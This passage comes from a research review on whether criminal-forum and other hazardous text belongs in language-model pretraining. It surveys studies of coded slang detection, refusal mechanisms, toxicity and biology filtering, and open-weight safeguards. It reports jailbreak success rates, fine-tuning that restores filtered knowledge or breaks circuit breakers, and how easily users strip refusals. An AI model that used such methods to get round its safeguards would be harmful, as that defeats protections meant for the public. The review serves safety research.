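This is the most direct evidence on whether a model needs to have seen a particular term, but it does not settle whether the model needs to have seen text by the people who use it. The researchers removed the models' knowledge of eight words but left the rest of their knowledge about opioids, which was extensive. In another part of the study, all four models flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the human labeller had marked as harmless. The researchers then found that Actavis was a company that used to make a codeine cough syrup, the main ingredient of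 a drink known as "lean". Results from models that have this knowledge are weak evidence of how a model trained without drug talk would have read the same tweets. Testing that would require filtering drug discussion out of the training data and running the test again.

Classifying tweets also differs from handling requests, because the models were prompted to look for opioids and a chatbot gets no such hint. People who tweet about drugs are not usually trying to get past a language model, either. On the other hand, a person who wants help has to say what they want done, which may reveal more than a passing remark would, as it did with the handbag seller.

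The sample also inflates the precision figure, because half of its tweets concerned opioids. Carpenter and colleagues ran a more realistic test, with the slang left in, on 5,895 tweets containing "smack", of which only 28 were about heroin. GPT-5 did well, with a precision of 0.833. Gemini found 27 of the 28 but had a precision of 0.375, so most of the tweets it flagged were not about heroin.

### Improvised terms

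Rarity is a much bigger problem for newly invented terms. In *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated such terms using text from five Reddit sections on drugs, hacking and the dark web. They picked 22 slang terms from the Drug Enforcement Administration's list, kept 20 sentences containing each one, and deleted all others that used it. They mixed the remaining 440 sentences into a collection of about 90 million tokens.

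Yuan and colleagues' program found none of the terms. The best earlier method found a tenth of them, with a precision of 0.006%. The researchers' own detector also relied on context. They trained it on sentences with half the words hidden, so that it had to infer the meaning from the rest. It found 53% of the terms with a precision of 0.461%, which the paper describes as a 76-fold improvement.

Despite the improvement, only about one flag in 217 (0.461%) was right, so a moderator would have to check about 50,000 flags to find about 230 terms. That is far better than the odds of about one in 200,000 from picking words at random, but still too inaccurate to use as an automatic filter. A chatbot has an easier job because it can use the whole request instead of searching for one word among millions. The test was also easier in one respect than detecting newly improvised code words. The 22 terms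 are established slang, rare only in this collection, and the underlying BERT model's original training data may have included some of them.

The researchers had removed nearly every use of the terms from the Reddit text, so the detector learned from it how people talk about drugs. JEDIS supports the same conclusion. Training on a community's text can help a small model detect a new term, even if the model has never seen that term.

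### Newer models on harder messages

Researchers have used general-purpose models to analyse criminal forums for some time. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (2024) describes using one to summarise more than 700 daily conversations from three cybercrime forums and extract details useful to security analysts. The researchers judged the results good enough to use. However, the model was given whole conversations, and a reader can follow the subject of a conversation without understanding every word.

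Single messages are harder to interpret. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) selected 100 difficult-looking messages from cybercrime-related servers on the chat platform Discord. In 73 of them, at least one term had a meaning that Wiktionary does not list. Two open-weight models from OpenAI explained each message, first on its own and then with the 20 messages before and after it. Graduate students compared the explanations with reference answers that an information security expert had reviewed.

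| Reader | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |
| Graduate students (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |

The numbers are full matches out of 100. Given the same surrounding messages, the larger model had more than ten times as many full matches as the students, and the difference probably comes from its training. This is a problem for premise 1. OpenAI does not say whether these models trained on forum archives, but if they did not, they learned a good deal of this language from ordinary text. The students were working in Japanese on mostly English slang, so their score is easy to beat. They could also use a language model while preparing the reference answers, which may have made those answers closer to what a model would write.

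The surrounding messages also helped the larger model more, adding 21 matches compared with 8 for the smaller model. Even so, the larger model's interpretations were fully correct for only 58 of the 100, partly correct for 23 and wrong for 19.

The model's mistakes were mostly of two kinds. It took coded phrases literally when the literal meaning made sense, in one case reading a reference to child sexual abuse material as a remark about food. It also misread local abbreviations. In "How much djs left?", it misread "djs", which meant the Australian department store David Jones, as a reference to discounts. Odd spelling and stray brackets, which defeat keyword filters, caused it fewer problems.

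*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, about 45% of which contained coded language. People used much of it to get around moderation when discussing sex, drugs or self-harm, rather than crime. With only four examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.771, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.816 and DeepSeek V4 reached 0.790. Adding a description of eleven ways to encode a meaning, such as swapping letters, using words that sound alike or giving an ordinary phrase a second meaning, raised the scores to 0.839, 0.830 and 0.822.

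The description mainly explained what sort of trick to look for, and did not have to list the code words in the posts. This suggests that models sometimes miss a code because nothing has prompted them to check for one, which training on more coded text would not necessarily fix. Sonnet, which scored highest without the description, gained only 1.4 points, so a description may help less when a model is already good at the task.

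### When exposure helps

Exposure clearly helps small encoders. Plain BERT represents drug talk poorly, and forum text teaches it both the general style and the vocabulary. A large model has usually learned the general style from other text. In the drug slang tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model working from written guidelines, had almost the same F1 as DarkBERT, about 0.56 on Reddit and 0.52 on Silk Road. GPT-4o-mini caught 79% of the slang, but most of its flags were wrong, while DarkBERT caught 57–58% and was more selective. Developers who want a small, cheap classifier for forum slang therefore have good reason to train it on forum text. The case for adding the same text to a large model's pretraining data is much weaker, though no one has run the ablation that would settle the question.

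The age of a term also matters. No archive covers a term invented for one exchange, such as "the blue folder", so a model that encounters one is in the same position as the four models given text about Pokémon. Exposure can help little with well-known slang, because large models already recognise most of it. The four models found at least 80% of the opioid tweets when the original slang was in place. Exposure to forums can therefore make a large difference only for terms that are old enough to be in an archive but too obscure for the model to have learned from other text.

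Among those, the best candidates are acronyms and ordinary words with a second meaning. The results for GPT-5.4 in the study by Firoozfar and colleagues show why. A cipher follows a rule, and once the prompt had described such rules, the share of posts with ciphers that the model caught went from 59% to 95%. With acronyms and other shortened forms it rose only from 59% to 72%, and with reused words and phrases from 56% to 71%. These were the two lowest figures of the eleven kinds. The meaning of such terms is a convention, which a reader has to have met somewhere. (The researchers sorted the posts using their own scheme, so the comparison between kinds is rougher than the percentages make it look.)

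Seeing a term in training is not always enough for a model to learn it, either. Llama got "KLASP" wrong even though its meaning is on a public page of the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that tracks extremism. The page may not have been in Llama's training data, or one page may have been too little for it to learn the meaning. If one page was not enough, a developer could repeat public explanations more often in the training data and leave the forums out. Repetition would not help with "djs", which probably means David Jones only to a small group of people, but an archive of other people's forums would probably not help either.

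Premise 1 is therefore true of some coded language, but nobody has measured how much. The share matters for r, the rise in refusals that forum text would have to produce. If a tenth of coded requests use terms that a large model could learn only from forums, and knowing the term improves recognition about as much as it did with the opioid tweets (21 to 41 points), recognition across all coded requests would rise by 2 to 4 points. The tenth is a guess, and the opioid figures come from tweets. Even on these assumptions, r could reach 2 to 4 points only if the model refused every additional request it recognised.

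## Whether recognition leads to better refusals

Premise 3 of the case for inclusion is that a model that recognises more harmful requests will refuse more of them. Nobody has tested this with criminal slang. The closest experiments used toxic and medical text, and their results appear to conflict. Adding toxic text to pretraining made a model's toxicity easier to suppress later, while removing medical text made a model better at refusing medical questions.

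### Recognising harm without refusing

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction among them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identified one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful. The model refused when its activations were pushed along the refusal direction, but this did not reverse its internal assessment of whether the instruction was harmful, so a model can refuse an instruction that its activations represent as harmless.

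Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what a model knows. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open-weight models by copying parts of the activations from one request into a closely matched one. Copying more moral content kept shifting the models' moral judgements, but beyond a single harm signal it did not change their refusals further. Some models were exceptions, such as Llama, whose refusals drew on moral content more broadly. If most models rely on a single harm signal, forum text could teach a model that "umbrellas" are counterfeit handbags without making it more likely to refuse the seller, unless the new knowledge also raised that signal.

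Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, switched off a tiny fraction of a model's parameters, chosen because they contributed to harmful answers. The model then gave far fewer such answers, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the answers, so the model had kept the knowledge needed to produce them.

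Post-training therefore has to connect recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Premise 3 should hold more strongly for models trained this way. It depends partly on what developers do after pretraining, which adding forum text to the pretraining data cannot replace.

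### What toxicity filters removed

The argument that models need some bad text draws heavily on *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered in different ways. To filter for toxicity, they removed every document above a chosen score on the Perspective API, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and profanity. The results below are for C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and show changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

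| Documents removed | Text kept | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made the models less toxic and worse at identifying toxicity, but the two effects differ greatly in size. Removing a quarter of the text cut toxic output by about a third and cost less than 2% in identification. (The Perspective API both chose the documents to remove and graded the output, which probably flatters the filters.)

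The strictest filter did most of its damage on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, where the score on the hardest part fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using slurs, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. People who write coded requests are also trying to get past a classifier, so the DynaHate result somewhat supports exposure. But Toxigen is subtle too, and the filter barely changed the score on it.

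Training on less text probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. When a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, models trained on the rest got better at identifying toxicity. The type of text also mattered in a test on the Pile, another large collection. Removing its books, about 7% of the text, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3%, while removing its "social" portion, which includes chat logs and posts from the technology site Hacker News, made no real difference. That portion was only about 1% of the collection and came from fairly respectable places, so it is a poor stand-in for a criminal forum. Still, much of the models' ability to identify abuse seems to have come from books and ordinary web pages.

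Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxicity before testing it, and the differences between models persisted. This matters for developers who plan to leave harmful text out of pretraining and make up for it later. The researchers recommended that developers use pretraining to prioritize a model's ability to identify toxic text, and rely on later methods to curb toxic output. They did not test whether those later methods would work better on a model that had read more toxic text.

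### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues tested this with text from 4chan. They expected toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share a direction. If toxicity shares one with informal speech, for example, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's informal speech.

They measure this overlap with a quantity called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, then the entanglement of concept i is

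E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The formula takes the absolute value because exactly opposite directions are also impossible to change separately, and it counts only the closest neighbour.

Suppose a model has three concepts and only two dimensions. If it spaces their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. Putting two of them 10 degrees apart and the third roughly at right angles to both lowers the third's entanglement to 0.09 but raises that of the other two to 0.98. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement of any concept is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.5 in this example.

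The researchers trained tiny four-dimensional models on sequences containing 12 patterns to see what determines how separately a model stores each concept. The lower limit on entanglement in this setup is 0.43, and the patterns that were common in training averaged about 0.8. Rarer patterns were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that of the rest as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text should store toxicity in a way that is hard to separate from other concepts, and adding more toxic text should make it easier to separate.

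They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of clean text, taken from C4, and the researchers raised the share of 4chan posts by five percentage points from one version to the next. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. General knowledge barely changed. In a comparison at equal amounts of training text, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models got steadily better at labeling Toxigen statements as toxic or not.

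For these larger models, the researchers used probes instead of calculating entanglement. Probes are simple classifiers that identify a concept from a model's activations. If a probe does well, the model has represented the concept clearly. Using 8,960 Toxigen statements, the researchers fitted a probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher for the version with 25% 4chan text than for the clean version, a statistically solid but small difference. The researchers put more weight on a group of heads with especially high accuracy, because the method they tried next relies on the best heads.

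### How much easier the toxicity was to remove

That method is steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. The researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths, and also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse, and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. To check whether a treatment made the model worse at ordinary text, they used language loss, which measures how badly a model predicts web text. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

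| Pretraining text | Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
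| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model on both tests, by a very large margin on Toxigen, at almost the same language loss. This is the paper's main result, and it holds at this steering strength.

The 4chan model's advantage is less secure when the steering is stronger. A fair comparison has to match the models by language loss, because the same steering raises the 4chan model's loss more. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering have nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At that level, the 4chan model still has less than half the clean model's toxicity on Toxigen, but its advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts disappears (14.28 against 13.33). The researchers also picked the 10% model because it did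 best on Toxigen under steering, so its Toxigen scores probably make it look somewhat better than it is.

Preference training is closer to what developers do in practice, and it gave a stronger result. It barely changed the clean model, but it cut the 4chan model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.08 to 13.02 with only a small rise in loss. Fine-tuning on example answers alone did much less, leaving the two models at 28.00 and 25.78 on the same test. Exposure to 4chan data therefore helped with preference training and with steering, though the advantage with steering depended on the test and the steering strength. It made little difference with fine-tuning.

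Another experiment came closer to testing refusal. The researchers counted how often 200 adversarial prompts got a model to give harmful answers. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, which the paper presents as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to such prompts.

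Those percentages correspond to 92 and 77 successes out of 200. If both models were equally vulnerable, with a success rate of about 42%, the difference between two such samples would have a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The observed difference of 7.5 points is 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Strong steering had also raised the 4chan model's language loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so part of any real difference could be due to a more damaged model being worse at answering anything.

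These results are hard to apply to forum archives because the archives are so small. If the toy experiment is a good guide, the effect depends on a concept's share of the training data. A tenth of a 10-trillion-token collection would be a trillion tokens, about a thousand times the size of the billion-token forum archive imagined earlier, and a developer could repeat that archive only a few times.

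### Taking medicine out

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the opposite approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing a subject from the training data and then trying to teach the model to refuse questions about it. They wanted to study dangerous knowledge, but the models they could train were too small to have a measurable amount of it, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

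The researchers compared two kinds of filtering. Document filtering removes a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical. Token filtering works on individual words or pieces of words, so a news story about a war can stay in the collection without its paragraph on a skin disease. The difference matters because about 77% of the pages contained some medical language. The document classifier flagged only 18% of pages, and about half of the text on those was not medical.

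Token filtering had two versions. Masking left the medical words in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, while removal replaced them in the input with a placeholder.

The researchers express the loss of ability as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation the filtered model used than an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. In the largest models, the slowdown was roughly 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with the size of the model.

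The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how well the models predict text, and the researchers also tested what the models could do. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. In open-ended answers, the models with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Scores in science and other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

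The knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. The researchers retrained the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally and then undergone unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much retraining text as the unlearned model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

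### Refusing what a model has never read

If a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it, these models should have been very hard to teach to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse commonly searched health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday instructions normally. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds, repeating the training three times.

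The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without notably more refusals of everyday instructions. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused everyday instructions almost as often as health questions. This problem mostly went away when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence, so it may have had more to do with how the model learned to phrase refusals than with a failure to tell the subjects apart.

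The unfiltered model's result counts against premise 3. If another model refused twice as often, the unfiltered model can have refused at most about half of the health questions, even after training on that exact task. Poor recognition does not explain its lower refusal rate, because it did slightly better than the filtered models when the researchers fitted probes to tell medical words from others.

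Rathi and Radford describe the earlier toxicity studies as evidence that removing bad text makes correct refusals harder to obtain. In those studies, Longpre and colleagues measured whether models could label toxic text, and Li and colleagues mainly measured how toxic the models' own writing was. Neither study measured such refusals. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from treating these three outcomes as the same.

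Rathi and Radford attribute the rest to a difference between the two subjects. A model trained without medical text has hardly seen words like "catheter", so it can refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones, without understanding medicine. This doesn't work for toxicity, because a hateful sentence may consist entirely of words the model has often read in harmless text. The way the words are combined makes the sentence hateful, and the model needs examples to learn that.

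The differences between the filters are consistent with this explanation. Removal, which keeps the model from seeing medical words at all, was the only method that improved refusals. Masking lets the model read the words, and document filtering leaves many of them in pages that are mostly about something else, so both make the difference between what the model has and hasn't seen less clear.

To check what a model loses by relying on such a shortcut, the researchers also fitted probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, two branches of medicine, the subject they had removed. Models with token filtering could still separate either branch from non-medical text, but they were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling the two apart. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to refuse questions about one branch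 and answer questions about another. Document filtering did not cause the same weakness. The test used only the smallest models, which have 61 million parameters.

### Which result applies to coded requests

Applying either result to coded requests requires inference. The shortcut depends on the request containing words the model has not seen, and coded requests often contain none. The handbag seller's message about forty umbrellas, for example, uses only common words, so a model that had never read a criminal forum would probably help with the listing.

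The medical experiment includes a small example of this. The researchers printed answers to five randomly chosen health questions from models that had not yet been trained to refuse. One question was how to tell a cold from Covid. All three filtered models treated "cold" as low temperature, and the one with token removal answered that a cold usually involves "a lack of heat". "Cold" is an ordinary word with a second meaning in medicine, just as "rat" has a second meaning on a hacking forum, and the models used the meaning they had learned. This is only one question, and larger models are much better at using context, but it is the kind of failure one would expect from the shortcut.

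This approach is more likely to work with newly coined words such as "ewhoring". If a developer removed every use of the word, the model might learn to refuse requests that contain it. But unfamiliar words also appear in misspelt messages, questions about new products and requests in less common languages, and a model that treated every unfamiliar word as suspicious might well refuse many of these. Rathi and Radford tested for unnecessary refusals using everyday instructions, which contain few unfamiliar words.

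Rathi and Radford removed medical text wherever their classifier found it, but excluding criminal forums removes only one source of text about crime. The training data would still include news stories about fraud, court judgments, security manuals and public discussions of drugs. A model would learn a great deal about crime from these and miss only some of the insiders' vocabulary. There would be no clear boundary between topics it had seen in training and topics it had not, so leaving out the forums would not bring the easier refusals found in the medical experiment.

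Many coded requests also require a model to make distinctions within a subject. A security analyst and a criminal might both ask why an antivirus program missed a particular rat. A shop selling genuine second-hand handbags and a counterfeiter both need help with their listings. If the weakness with neurology and infectious disease carries over to larger models, a model without the relevant knowledge would tend to refuse both people in each pair or help both.

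In these respects coded requests are more like toxicity than like medicine, because the same words can be innocent or harmful depending on how someone uses them. The results of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues are therefore the better guide, and they support some exposure. But coded requests differ from toxicity in another way. Toxic output is harmful because of its words, so a developer can suppress it by steering the model away from such words. The listing that the handbag seller wants would be polite and mention only umbrellas, so the model has to refuse because of what the seller intends to do with it.

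Exposure to forum text could still help indirectly. Developers can train models to refuse plainly worded requests about counterfeit goods. If forum text has taught a model to represent "umbrellas" much as it represents "counterfeit handbags", those refusals may carry over to coded requests without any coded examples in post-training. Researchers could test whether understanding a code is enough to activate the harmfulness direction, on which refusal seems to depend, without training a model on forum text. They could write the same harmful request in plain words and in known slang, then compare how strongly each version activates that direction in existing open-weight models.

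Even if the refusals carry over, the gain may be hard to measure. In the earlier rough calculation, forum text raised recognition by 2 to 4 points across all coded requests. If the model refused half of the additional requests it recognised, the gain in refusals, r, would be 1 to 2 points. When models already refuse about half of all requests, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes roughly 10,000 test requests per model, and a 1-point difference takes about four times as many. Using the same requests for both models would reduce these numbers, but a test with 200 prompts, like the one on the 4chan models, would almost certainly miss an effect of this size.

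## What removing hazardous text does to capabilities

The main argument for leaving hazardous text out of pretraining is that a model cannot pass on knowledge it never acquired, however the request is worded. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals far more easily than they can add missing knowledge. Filtering experiments also help estimate u, the marginal uplift in premise 4. If removing a body of text makes a model much less capable of harm, that text must have contributed to the capability. The loss sets an upper limit on u, since a criminal may be able to find the same knowledge elsewhere.

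Nobody has published a test of how removing forum text affects a model's capabilities. Filtering worked very well on biology in one large experiment, modestly on weapons data at Anthropic, and poorly on hacking at the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective material. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with harmless stand-ins, such as questions about which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells.

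The filter had two stages. Meta's Llama 3.3 compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any page with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of pages never reached the classifier, so running it took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

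The models behind the main results used a cruder version of this filtering. For the web text, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every page with two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the total. They filtered one model's final 50 billion tokens the same way, removing 9.4% of the documents. For another model, they used the classifier for the final decision at that stage, which removed 5.0%. The researchers say they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

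The usual test of what the models knew has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores slightly more. Filtering did not lower scores on general knowledge or common sense.

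The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models learned some of it but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added in post-training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke one of them, circuit breaking, but it did not have this effect on the filtered models.

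O'Brien and colleagues point out that ten thousand steps is still not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more for little money. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, since the creators of the test and its documents spent more than $200,000 on them. Forum text would be much easier to get, because forum members write it for nothing and crawlers can collect it. At the speed of this experiment, one pass through a billion-token forum archive would take about 56 hours on the same two processors. Leaving forums out of an open-weight model's training data would therefore limit people who use the model as it comes, but not a group that has an archive and time to train on it.

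### Knowledge in the prompt

Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers had Claude write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

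In 2025 the team played down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that anyone with a search tool could find and use the information without the model. By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, had changed his mind. He wrote that the paper had given a "too rosy" picture of filtering and should have stressed how little filtering alone protects an open-weight model. He thought the footnote reflected a time when people saw models as chatbots. O'Brien can program, but he gets much more done by having Claude agents run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, a criminal who could look something up may still gain a lot from a model that looks it up and acts on it. O'Brien still thinks that filtering prevents a model from learning the filtered material, but he wants developers to invest in safeguards that survive tampering.

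The same weakness could be useful for coded language. A model that has never read a criminal forum could presumably use a glossary of slang in its prompt, much as Llama used the quoted incel posts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude write two versions of the hazardous documents, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one filled with school-level cell biology. Adding these documents to the last stage of training worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on them often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test. These results are discouraging for keeping forum tutorials in the data with their working steps garbled, although the higher scores may reflect better guessing more than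 real knowledge.

### Weapons data at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed those above a chosen score and pretrained matching models with and without them. They report that filtering reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, a figure that is easy to misread.

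The test is multiple choice, with 25% as the score for guessing. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. The reported reduction is the share of the margin above guessing that disappeared:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

Subtracting lucky guesses is reasonable, and the drop is much larger than the error margin of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above random guessing, so it had learned little of this material even without filtering. The result is therefore better evidence of whether filtering can work than of how much danger it would remove from a capable model. At the chosen threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce any of the harmless abilities tested, including ordinary chemistry and biology.

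Anthropic's difficulty in choosing a filter suggests that one for criminal slang would also be hard to choose. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested classifiers on harmful and harmless ones written by Claude. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, at an F1 of 0.96, just ahead of a small fine-tuned model at 0.94. But when the researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, the score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly on weapons questions. The small classifier alone worked better as a filter. Chen and colleagues think real web pages may differ too much from the invented ones. Invented forum posts would probably be an even worse guide, since a model can only write them in slang it already knows.

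The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much blunter, which may explain why it removed more. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has since said that narrow filtering had fairly small effects on models' abilities with chemical and biological weapons. Broader filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research, and said that Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations. A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that their models had kept college-level knowledge of biology. The team had replaced some of the removed pages with harmless biology, and it was unclear whether Anthropic had tried the same.

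OpenAI's results seem to have been worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, as a case where filtering was ineffective. OpenAI had reused its filters from GPT-4o, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. A fact that appears on 40 pages will still appear on about 20, and a large model may need only a few to learn it.

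Researchers who study filtering answered that OpenAI had not disclosed how much text it removed or how sophisticated its filter was. O'Brien and colleagues make the same complaint about every large developer that mentions filtering. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether filtering failed on gpt-oss or OpenAI filtered only lightly.

Filtering does not always remove harmful knowledge from models trained on genomes and proteins instead of ordinary text, though their developers rely heavily on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that the developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. However, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which harmful knowledge persisted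 in such models and common techniques could recover it. One likely reason is that harmless sequences resemble the missing ones closely enough for a model to learn much of the same biology from them.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The closest case to removing forum text is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company kept general coding but removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. Moonshot said it did not want its open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability.

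The company compared the released model with a version without these cuts. In the test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets a short hint and both the source code and the compiled version of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

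| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, K3, compared with 57.2 points higher when the data was included, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from something that Moonshot left in.

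By Maier's account, Moonshot AI traced the growth in hacking skill to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective text. It made its cuts at those two stages. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the new model apparently kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering out hacking material from the start of pretraining, which was not tested here, might well have reduced the score by more than 9.5 points.

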